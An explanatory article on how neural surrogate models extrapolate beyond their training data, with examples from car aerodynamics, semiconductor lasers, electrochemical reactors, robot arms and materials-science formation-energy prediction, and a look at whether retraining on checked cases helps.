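# Neural predictors outside their training data, and whether retraining on checked cases can make them reliable there

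## What a neural predictor learns, and what counts as outside its training data

A neural predictor is a neural network trained on examples to predict a quantity from a description of a case. It might predict a crystal's energy from a description of the crystal, or tomorrow's temperature from today's weather. When engineers use such a network in place of a slow computer simulation or a laboratory test, they call it a surrogate. Surrogates are often accurate on cases like those in their training data, but they can be badly wrong on other cases, and the output may not show it.

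Car aerodynamics is one example. Drag, the force of air resisting a car's motion, depends on the car's shape and affects fuel use and electric range. Engineers compute it with a physics solver, a program that solves physical equations. For airflow the method is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), and one run can take hours. A neural surrogate takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026), which compared five surrogates on five sets of simulated vehicles. Some surrogates directly output the drag coefficient, a number that expresses drag independently of a car's size and speed. Others predict the pressure and friction at each point of the car's surface, and a short calculation adds these up into drag.

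### Training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from N examples, each pairing a car shape xᵢ with the drag yᵢ that a solver computed for it. An optimisation procedure then changes the weights in small steps to lower the average error

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's prediction and ℓ measures its distance from yᵢ. Nothing in this formula refers to air. The physics of the flow enters only through the N answers (some networks add physical equations to the training objective, but the plain recipe does not). Shapes missing from the list add nothing to the sum, so training puts no direct constraint on the predictions for them. Many functions fit the same examples about equally well and disagree elsewhere.

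To measure accuracy, developers usually set aside a random part of the examples before training and test the network on those. Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, did this with DrivAerNet++, a public collection of about 8,000 car simulations. On 1,154 held-out cars, the best of eleven models scored 0.96 out of 1 for surface pressure. But all the cars in the collection were generated by varying eight base shapes, so a held-out car tends to closely resemble some of the cars in the training set. The score is therefore a sound estimate of accuracy on new cars from the same generator, but weak evidence of accuracy on a car that a designer draws by hand.

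### Measures of error

Three measures recur in this field. The mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes, in the units of the quantity. The mean percentage error divides each mistake by the true value before averaging. The score R² compares the mistakes with the natural spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect predictor scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

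Suppose a surrogate predicts the drag coefficients of five cars and is 0.02 too high on each.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D | Car E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Prediction | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The mean absolute error is only 0.02 and the mean percentage error is 7.4%, but R² is 1 − 0.0020/0.0010 = −1. The numerator is the sum of the squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their average, 0.27.

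The same surrogate still ranks the five cars perfectly. If it had predicted the true values in reverse order, from 0.29 for car A down to 0.25 for car E, the percentage error would have been only a little higher, at 8.9%, but an engineer would have picked the worst car as the best. So a drag surrogate can be accurate enough to compare designs but not to state their drag, or the other way round. *HGPTrans* (2026), which describes a network that predicts drag coefficients of real vehicles, supports using the network for early screening among cars of the same category but advises care with the absolute values.

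### Three ways a case can be new

The simplest kind of novelty is a parameter value outside the trained range, such as a car longer than any in the training set. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four industrial simulations by splitting each dataset along its dominant input parameter, training on one side and testing on the other. In hot rolling, where rollers press a metal slab into a sheet, the normalised error of a network called Transolver rose from 0.028 inside the trained range to 0.939 outside it. The error of GraphSAGE, the best network on that task, still rose about elevenfold, from 0.024 to 0.261. In sheet metal forming, Transolver's error rose only from 0.067 to 0.072. How much the error grows outside the trained range thus depends on how the physics behaves there.

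A case can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. If the long cars in a training set are all low and the short ones all tall, a long, tall car is new even though its length and height are both within range. DrivAerNet++ varies 26 shape parameters. Classing each as "low" or "high" gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations, and 8,000 simulations can cover only about one in 8,000 of them. Almost every held-out car is therefore a new combination, yet the held-out scores are high. Presumably the effects of most shape parameters add up in a regular way, and large errors are more likely where parameters interact strongly.

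In the third kind of novelty, which statisticians call concept shift, the relation between input and output changes. For example, a surrogate might take only the car's shape as input and be trained on simulations that all ran at 38.9 metres per second. At 30 metres per second the same car has about 40% less drag force, because drag grows roughly with the square of speed, but the network would still predict the same drag because speed is not one of its inputs. A change in which inputs occur is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

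A changed relation is hard to detect from the inputs alone, and the car data suggest how much it can matter. Nerrise and colleagues trained surrogates on DrivAerML, a dataset of variations on one notchback car (a car with a distinct boot), and applied them to other datasets without retraining. They also measured the distance from each new shape to its nearest training shape, as the average gap between the two surfaces in body lengths. The figures below are for GeoTransolver, the surrogate with the lowest drag error on its own data.

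| Test vehicles | Median distance to nearest training shape | Mean drag error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cars from DrivAerML | 0.018 | 0.8% |
| Road cars from DrivAerNet++ | 0.020 | 50% |
| SUVs | 0.022 | 199% |
| Windsor bodies (simplified test shapes) | 0.034 | 99% |
| Ahmed bodies (simplified test shapes) | 0.036 | 87% |

The distance barely changes between the first two rows, but the error grows sixtyfold. DrivAerNet++ comes from simulations with a different turbulence model, a coarser mesh and a different air speed. All five surrogates predicted surface pressure on DrivAerNet++ less accurately than a baseline that assigns each car's average pressure to every point on that car, so their R² was below zero.

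Nerrise and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two sources of trouble. In simplified form,

|error on new data − error on old data| ≤ L × (distance between the two sets of shapes) + δ.

L limits how fast the surrogate's error can change with shape, and δ is the largest difference between its expected errors on the same shape under the two simulation set-ups. Collecting more varied shapes shrinks the first term but does not change δ. We cannot tell from the experiment how large each term was, because the shapes differed as well as the set-ups. Even when the average gap is small, a change at the rear edge can strongly affect the airflow.

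In practice the two kinds of shift can be impossible to tell apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the old and new data do not cover the same inputs, because no input then has both an old and a new answer to compare. Many methods for adapting a model to new data assume that the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. That is reasonable in the benchmark of Setinek and colleagues, where the input parameters fully determine each simulation, but the relation may change between simulation and wind tunnel.

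### Two definitions of extrapolation

Researchers call a case out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training examples. A model may predict such a case well or badly. Elrefaie and colleagues trained Transolver on two of three body styles and tested it on the one left out. R² for surface pressure was 0.954 for notchbacks, 0.91 for estate cars and 0.61 for fastbacks, whose roof slopes down to the tail in one line, compared with 0.958 on the ordinary held-out test. Part of the severe drop for fastbacks may be due to having less training data, since leaving them out also cut the training set from more than 5,000 cars to 2,231. Elrefaie and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the smaller training set from that of the unfamiliar body style.

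*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives two formal definitions of extrapolation and describes them as not completely compatible. Under the first, extrapolation happens outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that the process behind the data could have produced. Under the second, it happens outside the convex hull of the training points. With two parameters, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. With any number of parameters, a case x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights αᵢ that sum to 1.

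Under the hull definition, nearly every new point in high dimensions can count as outside the training data, even when it comes from the same distribution as the training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) made this widely known. It starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ examples. It is this high because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near the surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every new point is near the edge, where few others surround it.

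The number of examples needed for new cases to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. That dimension can be large even when the data have few degrees of freedom, because they can lie on a curved set. A car with 26 shape parameters has 26 degrees of freedom, even if a network takes it in as 10,000 surface points with 30,000 coordinates, but the smallest flat space containing such cars may have many more than 26 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues tested a curve, which has one degree of freedom, bent through many dimensions, and the number of examples needed still grew exponentially. Replacing raw images with a trained network's internal representation, the list of numbers by which the network describes a case, did not help either. With a million training images from ImageNet and 10 of the representation's 512 dimensions, 90% of test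 images fell inside the hull. This dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate on almost every test image, even those from the same source as their training data, and they classify most of them correctly. This doesn't show that networks are good at extrapolation in the everyday sense. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of accuracy, and they call for better geometric definitions. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes that the hull can also enclose large areas without any training data, especially when the inputs are correlated. For example, if a training set holds only long, low cars and short, tall ones, a car of medium length and height lies inside the hull but has no training car near it.

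The support definition avoids some of these problems but is hard to apply, because we have only samples from the distribution, and its support includes regions where samples are very rare. Engineers need a looser definition, in which the training domain is the region of possible cases that the training examples cover well. Interpolation is prediction inside this region, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. The region has no sharp boundary, and its extent depends on how one measures the similarity of two cases, which is what much of the dispute about neural predictors is about.

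### Retraining on checked cases, and three views of the limit

When a surrogate fails on new cases, engineers can add such cases to its training data. In validated retraining, a model proposes new cases, such as car shapes for which it predicts low drag. A checker then supplies the right answer or judges the model's answer. The checker may be a solver, an experiment, a proof or rule test, or a vote among models. Engineers retrain the model with the results and repeat the process.

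Retraining on a few simulations can make a network more accurate on new cars but less accurate on the original ones. Retraining GeoTransolver on ten simulations from DrivAerNet++ reduced its relative error in surface pressure on that dataset from 1.27 to 0.21, but raised its error on the original cars from 0.04 to 0.20. The same network trained from scratch on those ten simulations also reached 0.20 on DrivAerNet++, so the earlier training had contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the new cars. Including old simulations in the retraining prevented most of the increase in error on the original cars.

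How much retraining on checked cases can help depends on how fundamental a network's limits are, and there are three views on this. The most sceptical is that a fitted network cannot be relied on outside its data, because its predictions there follow from its construction rather than from evidence. Common types of network, for example, continue in straight lines. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes these failures to flexible models assuming almost nothing about how the data arise. A more hopeful view is that most new cases are closer to the data than they look, since a case can be statistically new and still lie near familiar ones in the network's representation. The third view is that every network is reliable only within some region at any given time, but each round of retraining on checked cases enlarges that region.

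These views disagree about where information on an unseen case can come from. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines which assumptions about the target function make stable extrapolation possible and how far it can extend, and gives guarantees for certain very smooth functions. A sceptic can accept these results but reply that a car's drag may not be that smooth, since it may jump when the airflow separates from the rear window. Someone who trusts learned representations expects training on varied data to supply the missing information, while a defender of retraining expects the checker to supply it.

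The views differ on several questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether networks can predict events more extreme than any in their training data, and record-breaking weather is a natural test of this. Another is whether a model can detect inputs outside its training domain, since a retraining loop needs some way to locate the model's errors in order to select which cases to check. Design raises a harder problem, because a search for the lowest predicted drag may favour exactly those shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates. The views also differ on how accurate the checker must be, and on whether retraining makes a model reliable beyond cases similar to those checked.

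## The view that a fitted network cannot be relied on outside its data

The most sceptical of the three views starts from the point that samples from one range do not determine a function's values outside it. For example, x² and a function that equals x² up to x = 1 and then continues as the straight line 2x − 1 have identical samples between 0 and 1. Training on those samples therefore produces the same network for both functions, with the same prediction at x = 2, where the correct values are 4 and 3. The network can match at most one of them. Which one it matches, if either, depends on the network's construction and the training procedure, and in many engineering surrogates these favour straight lines.

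### Straight pieces between the samples

The usual building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, wx + b). It outputs zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. A network with one layer of such units computes

f(x) = c + Σ aₖ max(0, wₖx + bₖ).

Each unit adds at most one kink, at x = −bₖ/wₖ, and the function is a straight line between kinks. Further layers can add more kinks but never a curve. With several inputs, the pieces are flat and meet along creases. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of twelve ReLU units to trace a circle of radius 1. The network produced a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius was wrong by up to 0.08.

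The error of a straight piece against a curved target depends on the width of the piece and the curvature of the target. A line through the curve x² at two points a and b, a distance h apart, differs from the curve by (x − a)(b − x) between those points. This gap is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4. The second derivative f″, which measures curvature, is 2 for x², so the largest gap is h²f″/8. For any smooth target, the gap is at most h² × max|f″| / 8. Halving the spacing cuts this bound to a quarter, but the error disappears only where the target is itself straight.

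Shifting the line by half the largest gap spreads the error evenly above and below the curve and gives the best possible straight piece, with an error of h²f″/16. Trained networks do worse. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with 24 networks of eight sizes, and the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest achievable with the same number of equal pieces. More data reduced the error mainly by putting the kinks in better places. Raising the number of samples from 5 to 150 for a twelve-unit network cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but increased the number of kinks in use only from 10 to 12.

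This becomes a problem for a surrogate only at the edge of its training domain and beyond. Inside the domain, the pieces can be small enough for any practical tolerance, though their number grows steeply with the number of inputs.

### The outermost piece

Beyond the last training example, no data make the network bend again, so its outermost linear piece continues indefinitely. A network that fits x² closely from 0 to 1 ends with a slope of about 2, the slope of x² at x = 1, so it predicts about 2x − 1 for larger x.

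| x | True value x² | Prediction 2x − 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 64% |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81% |

The absolute error is (x − 1)², the square of the distance from the edge.

A network with finitely many pieces must become straight eventually, but in principle it could bend many times in the empty space first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that under certain conditions it straightens quickly. Pick any direction v from the origin, go out to the point tv and take a further step hv. As t grows, the slope of the prediction,

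[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h,

approaches a constant β that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε.

The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on squared error. It assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, its starting weights are random with a particular scaling, and the training steps are infinitesimally small. No real surrogate meets these conditions exactly. But Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, and the predictions often became linear close to the training data. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. Wu and colleagues later extended the linearity result to networks with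 more than two layers.

For classifiers, the same geometry produces high confidence. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the differences between scores into probabilities. Far from the data, each score changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the top two normally keeps growing. If there are two classes and the gap starts at zero and grows by 2 per unit of distance, the classifier's confidence is 88% at distance 1, 98% at distance 2 and 99.995% at distance 5. Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU networks can reach arbitrarily high confidence far from any training example. Their result concerns class probabilities, whereas a surrogate that outputs a single drag value gives no confidence estimate. In both cases, the network performs the same kind of calculation far from the data as near them, so the output alone does not show that a prediction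 is unreliable.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not cover the smooth units that many newer networks use instead of ReLU. Two common ones, GELU and Swish (also called SiLU), are rounded versions of ReLU that flatten out on one side and approach a sloped line on the other. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000. Sigmoid units flatten out on both sides, and a network of them levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Because its output is bounded, its error against x² grows without limit.

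Kang and colleagues, whose experiments Rocha and colleagues discuss, found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant prediction as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best single guess for the whole training set. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit the claim of unbounded straight-line error to networks that predict unbounded quantities and do not normalise their internal values. They add that drifting towards the average may be the more dangerous failure, since people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

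### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues argue from these observations that a model generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if its computation there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. By structurally equivalent they mean that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves its relations on every admissible input. For example, a program that multiplies x by itself is equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a function made of straight segments fitted to samples of x² is not, however small its error on the samples.

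The rule applies to the calculation that produces the prediction, not to how that calculation was found. For example, a neural network may guide the search for a formula, as long as the formula then produces the prediction.

In one of their experiments, a network fitted its training data well but predicted badly outside it. The target was sin(x² + y²), a pattern of ripples around the origin, and the training data were 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin. A network built from sine units had a training loss 10 to 100 times lower than a ReLU network's. At distances of 2.2 to 4, its error was between 1.10 and 1.31, against 2.33 for the ReLU network. Always answering zero would have given an average error below 1, since the target stays between −1 and 1. Separately trained ReLU networks also agreed with one another much more closely than with the target. A program that searched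 through combinations of simple operations found the formula sin(x² + y²) itself, and its error was about 10⁻¹⁶ where they evaluated it outside the training range.

The formula search succeeded because sine was among the operations it could use. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula that fitted the training data poorly. A wrong formula can also fit well. In the example that opened this section, such a search would probably return x² for both functions and be wrong about the second. So an exact formula also depends on the assumption that the process belongs to the class of formulas searched, which the data cannot fully confirm. The advantage of a formula is that an engineer can read it and judge whether it makes physical sense.

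Small errors can also build up when one fitted model's output is the next one's input, or when a model repeatedly takes its own output as input. If each of n steps adds an error of at most ε and magnifies incoming errors by at most a factor L, the total error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), and an exact step adds nothing to this sum. With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1.5, the limit is 0.0001 after one step and about 0.66 after twenty.

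Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a fitted network that, on new cases chosen by an adversary, exactly matches a process that is not itself piecewise linear. This test is very demanding because, almost by definition, only an exact model agrees exactly with a process everywhere. The criterion is therefore most convincing as a statement about unlimited extrapolation. An engineer cannot use it to predict how fast a good approximation gets worse just past the edge of the data.

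### How error grows with distance in engineering surrogates

Three surrogates from 2026 give some idea of this. In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) trained a network of Swish units on 3,499 simulated designs of a semiconductor laser. The network predicted six measures of performance from 12 properties of the laser's layers, with R² above 0.91 for all six on held-out designs. The waveguide, which helps to confine the light, was at most 500 nanometres thick in the training data. Verrinder and Markham then took one design with an 80-nanometre waveguide and changed only that thickness, increasing it to 1,000 nanometres.

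The predictions diverged from the simulation past 500 nanometres. For internal loss, the light the device wastes, the surrogate got the direction of the trend wrong as soon as the thickness left the trained range. An engineer using the surrogate to decide whether a thicker waveguide would reduce the loss would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using the simulator. This result comes from a single sweep of one parameter from one starting design, and Verrinder and Markham expect predictions to diverge at different rates for different parameters.

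That dependence can be strong, as in a surrogate for an electrochemical reactor, a channel in which a liquid flows between two electrodes and reacts at their surfaces. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026) trained a network to predict the concentration of a dissolved substance. They trained it without solved examples, by penalising violations of the physical equations at randomly chosen points inside the parameters' training ranges. Its mean error within those ranges was about 1%. They then drew one parameter at a time from above its range, up to twice the range's width beyond the upper limit, and kept the others within theirs.

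| Parameter outside its trained range | Growth in mean error |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.16 times |
| Inlet concentration | 1.31 times |
| Flow velocity | 2.34 times |
| Diffusivity | 2.34 times |
| Overpotential at the anode | 27.7 times |

The reaction rate depends exponentially on the overpotential, the extra voltage that drives the reaction. At 300 kelvin, the exponential factor in the rate is about 330 at 0.3 volts, the top of the trained range, and about 36 million at 0.9 volts, the highest value tested.

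Temperature enters the equations only through the ratio of overpotential to temperature. Raising the temperature lowers this ratio, so the ratio stays within the trained range even when the temperature is far outside its own. Cases inside the training ranges but with every parameter near one of its limits had 3.15 times the usual error, a larger increase than the table shows for four of its five parameters. How far each parameter lay outside its training range was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error.

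The third example is less favourable to the sceptical view. Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on 80,000 simulated designs of a flexible robot arm that bends when tendons pull on it (*Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*). The predicted shapes were off by roughly 10% on new designs within the training ranges. The researchers then moved all the design parameters beyond their upper limits together, in steps of 5% up to 20%.

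In the first step the networks became more accurate, and some reached 97%. The new robots were often stiffer, so they bent less and their shapes were easier to predict. After that the errors grew, and one network's errors grew so fast that it went from the most accurate of the four to the least. Another network, a plain version of a design called DeepONet, had errors that began to rise in the same way but then levelled off, and it was the most accurate at the largest distances.

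Frieden and colleagues do not explain why the error levelled off. Part of the reason may be that the network's predictions and the robot's shape are both bounded, which limits how large the error can get. The network is made of tanh units, which flatten out on both sides like sigmoid units, and no part of the arm can be further from the base than the arm is long. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network whose error grew fastest also used tanh units. That network predicted the arm's centre line and orientation instead of the tendon positions, and Frieden and colleagues suspect that converting its output into a valid rotation amplified the errors. Also, 20% is a short distance, and the levelling off may not continue beyond it.

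### Where networks do extrapolate

If networks fail outside their data because they continue in straight lines, they should succeed when the target is linear, and they do. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same idealised conditions as before, a two-layer ReLU network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. A box of inputs around the origin is enough. In their experiments, the error outside the data was small when this condition held and much larger when one input variable was constant or always negative in the training data.

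Correlated inputs can break the condition. If all the long cars in the training data are low, no example lies in the direction "longer and taller" from the average car, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in that direction even if the true relation is linear.

The same holds for targets made of several straight pieces, as long as the training data include every kink. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can learn |x| and continue it correctly at any distance from the data. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data cover only three teeth, it will not produce the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues regard these cases as the best evidence for their criterion, because lack of data or poor optimisation alone would not explain why success depends so closely on the form of the target.

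Engineers can widen the range of targets by building known structure into a model. A familiar case is the drag coefficient. Drag force is approximately

F = ½ ρ v² A C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the car's frontal area and C the drag coefficient. If a network predicts only C and this formula supplies the rest, the model can be used at speeds that appear nowhere in the training data, as long as C itself hardly changes with speed. It gains no accuracy on unfamiliar shapes, since the shape still passes through the fitted network.

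Rocha and colleagues state this view as a rule that a predicted quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted component on the path from input to output. They tested it on the target 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre. Some networks received only r, so their output could not depend on the angle. This built-in symmetry kept their error low at angles missing from the training data (0.046, compared with 0.049 on familiar cases), but not at unfamiliar distances, where their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of networks without the symmetry.

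Conservation laws work in a similar way. A Hamiltonian neural network learns a function for the energy of a mechanical system and derives the motion from it, so the learned energy stays constant by construction. The predicted path can still depart from the true one because the learned energy may differ from the true energy. The reactor surrogate had weaker protection because its equations were enforced through a penalty in the training objective rather than built into the network. The penalty discouraged violations only at points inside the training ranges, and nothing enforced the equations beyond them.

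A network's design can also include some steps of the calculation it has to learn. To find the shortest route through a road network, for example, a standard method repeatedly looks at each place, adds each neighbour's distance so far to the length of the connecting road, and takes the smallest sum. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, predicted well on larger graphs and unfamiliar road lengths if the training data were suitably varied and the networks' design already contained non-linear steps such as taking this minimum. The fitted part then had to learn only a linear relation, such as the addition of lengths. Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their layers, and proved that outside the training data these follow polynomials, which can curve. That helps if the true relation is a polynomial of the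 right kind, but otherwise a high-degree polynomial can depart from the truth faster than a straight line would.

In all these cases, a person knew something about the target and built it into the model. Nobody has a simple formula for a car's drag as a function of its shape, so this remedy covers only part of the problem.

### Whether a design needs exact structure

An engineer who needs an answer within 5% does not need exact agreement, and certainly not at unlimited distance. In the x² example, the straight continuation stays within 5% of the true value until x is about 1.29, which is 29% of the training range beyond its edge. More generally, if the last piece has the right value and slope at the edge, its error at a distance d beyond is at most

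½ × M × d²,

where M is the largest curvature of the target between the edge and the new case. For an absolute tolerance τ, the prediction is safe up to a distance of √(2τ/M). A function with a hundredth of the curvature can be followed ten times as far.

This answers the strict form of the sceptical view, but a sceptic can reasonably reply that M describes the target in a region without data, so the data cannot determine it. An engineer may know from theory that a quantity changes gently, and can then justify extrapolating some distance. But for the reactor's overpotential, M grows exponentially with distance, and where a car's drag jumps, no finite M exists.

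With an initial error of about 1%, growth by a factor of 2.34 would leave the reactor surrogate's mean error below 3%. On average, the surrogate would therefore have met a 5% requirement for four of the five parameters, far outside its training ranges. For the fifth, the overpotential, the mean error would have been near 28%. Knowledge of the equations suggests which parameter is dangerous, but Fernández-García and colleagues needed a conventional solver to measure the errors. Meeting a tolerance on values also does not ensure that the predicted trend is right. Just past 500 nanometres, the laser surrogate's predicted loss may still have been close to the simulated value, even though the prediction was already changing in the wrong direction.

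Demanding exactness only of surrogates would also be unfair. Physics solvers for turbulent flow usually contain approximate turbulence models, with constants that researchers fitted to experiments, and engineers apply these solvers to shapes that were not in those experiments. Under a strict reading of the criterion, such a solver is not exact for the real car either. But it is more trustworthy on a new shape than a network fitted to its output, because it still enforces conservation of mass and momentum, and only part of the calculation depends on fitted constants.

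A rough prediction can also be useful if a more reliable calculation follows it. In *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, Giacomini and Huerta (2025) trained a ReLU network to predict the best distribution of material in a structure from the position and angle of the load on it. The network's relative squared error was about 12% on randomly chosen test cases. When they removed whole regions of positions and angles from the training data and tested the network there, the error averaged 29% and reached 60% in the worst of twelve arrangements.

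Giacomini and Huerta then used the network's layouts as starting points for an optimiser that solves the equations of elasticity at every step. In five test cases from the regions without training data, the final designs came within 4% of the reference designs in compliance, a measure of how much a structure deforms under load. This comparison is slightly loose because the amounts of material differed by a few per cent. The optimiser needed 53% fewer steps on average than from a standard start. The network therefore saved time, and its poor accuracy outside its data did not carry over into the final designs because the optimiser recalculated the physics.

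## The view that most new cases are closer to the data than they look

The reactor surrogate stayed accurate at temperatures outside its training data because the ratio of overpotential to temperature was still one that the data covered. An engineer who had described each case by this ratio would not have called the new cases extrapolation. According to the second view of the limit, which generalises from such examples, many cases look new only because of how people describe them, and a good representation places them among familiar cases, where a fitted network is usually accurate.

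The largest tests of this view come from materials science, where public databases hold computed properties of hundreds of thousands of crystals and researchers can leave any part of chemistry out of the training data. The models usually predict formation energy, the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements, which helps determine whether the compound is stable. It is measured in electronvolts (eV) per atom. The physics solver is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation.

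### Predicting compounds of an unseen element

Many networks receive each element as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position reserved for that element. Any two of these codes are equally far apart, so the code for magnesium is as different from the code for calcium as it is from the code for oxygen. Training adjusts the weights for a position using the examples that have a 1 there. If the training set contains no magnesium, the weights for magnesium remain essentially arbitrary, and they affect every prediction for a magnesium compound.

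A list of physical properties avoids this problem. Magnesium lies between beryllium and calcium in its column of the periodic table. Its electronegativity, which measures how strongly an atom attracts electrons, is 1.31, between beryllium's 1.57 and calcium's 1.00. A network that has learned how energy depends on such properties can apply that relation to magnesium. *ElemNet*, a 2018 paper on a network that uses only a compound's composition, gives a similar example. A model trained without any titanium oxide could still use the fact that titanium and oxygen differ in electronegativity about as much as aluminium and oxygen do.

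### Over 700 tests with part of chemistry left out

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) measured how far this kind of transfer goes in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They used three databases of DFT results: the Materials Project (146,000 entries), JARVIS (76,000) and OQMD (about a million). For each test they removed one group of materials, trained on the rest and tested on the removed group. A group might be all materials with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain crystal symmetry. They ran over 700 tests on groups of at least 200 materials.

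They compared five models. ALIGNN is a graph neural network that works from the atoms in a crystal, the distances between them and the angles between bonds. A second network uses the density of electrons around each atom, and a language model called LLM-Prop uses a written description of the crystal. The other two, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees instead of using a neural network. The trees sort materials by thresholds on 273 calculated properties.

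Li and colleagues left out one element at a time from the Materials Project, so the training data contained no bond between that element and any other. ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and XGBoost in 68%. When they removed all compounds with any element from the fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table, ALIGNN's R² was still between 0.95 and 0.97.

Generalizing to unseen symmetries proved even easier. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test that left a space group, the finest of the three symmetry classes, out of the training data. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains near-copies of them.

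XGBoost uses decision trees, which cannot continue a trend because their prediction is constant within each region that the thresholds mark out. When it predicts an unseen group well, that group probably lies mostly in regions that the training data cover.

A model can lose considerable accuracy and still reach an R² of 0.95. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on randomly held-out materials, which leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 5% at 0.95. For materials with the same spread of energies, typical errors at 0.95 are about three and a half times as large. The failures were mostly on nonmetals, above all hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine. They were also severe, with R² below zero for hydrogen and fluorine.

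### Statistical and representational novelty

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by separating two meanings of out-of-distribution. A test set is statistically new if some attribute, such as which elements occur, is distributed differently than in the training data. It is representationally new if its cases lie outside the region the training cases occupy in the representation. All their tests were statistically new, but only some were representationally new.

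To tell the two apart, they took the representation of each material from the trained network and compressed it with UMAP, a method that draws a two-dimensional map and tries to keep similar cases together. They then estimated how densely the training materials surround each test material. Up to a constant, this density is

ρ(z) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²),

where z is the position of the test material on the map, the zᵢ are the positions of the N training materials, and h sets how near a neighbour must be to count. A training material very close to z adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues counted a test material as inside the training domain if its density exceeded a fixed threshold.

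In the test that left magnesium out of JARVIS, 76% of the magnesium compounds were inside the domain by this measure. R² was much lower for the other 24%. With oxygen left out, only 13% of the oxygen compounds were inside. R² was above 0.9 for these but close to 0 for the 87% outside.

The density measure separates good predictions from bad ones within a single test without using the test materials' true energies, so it largely avoids the circularity of calling every success interpolation and every failure extrapolation. It is still a rough guide, because a two-dimensional map can distort distances, the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and individual errors vary widely even though the average error falls as density rises.

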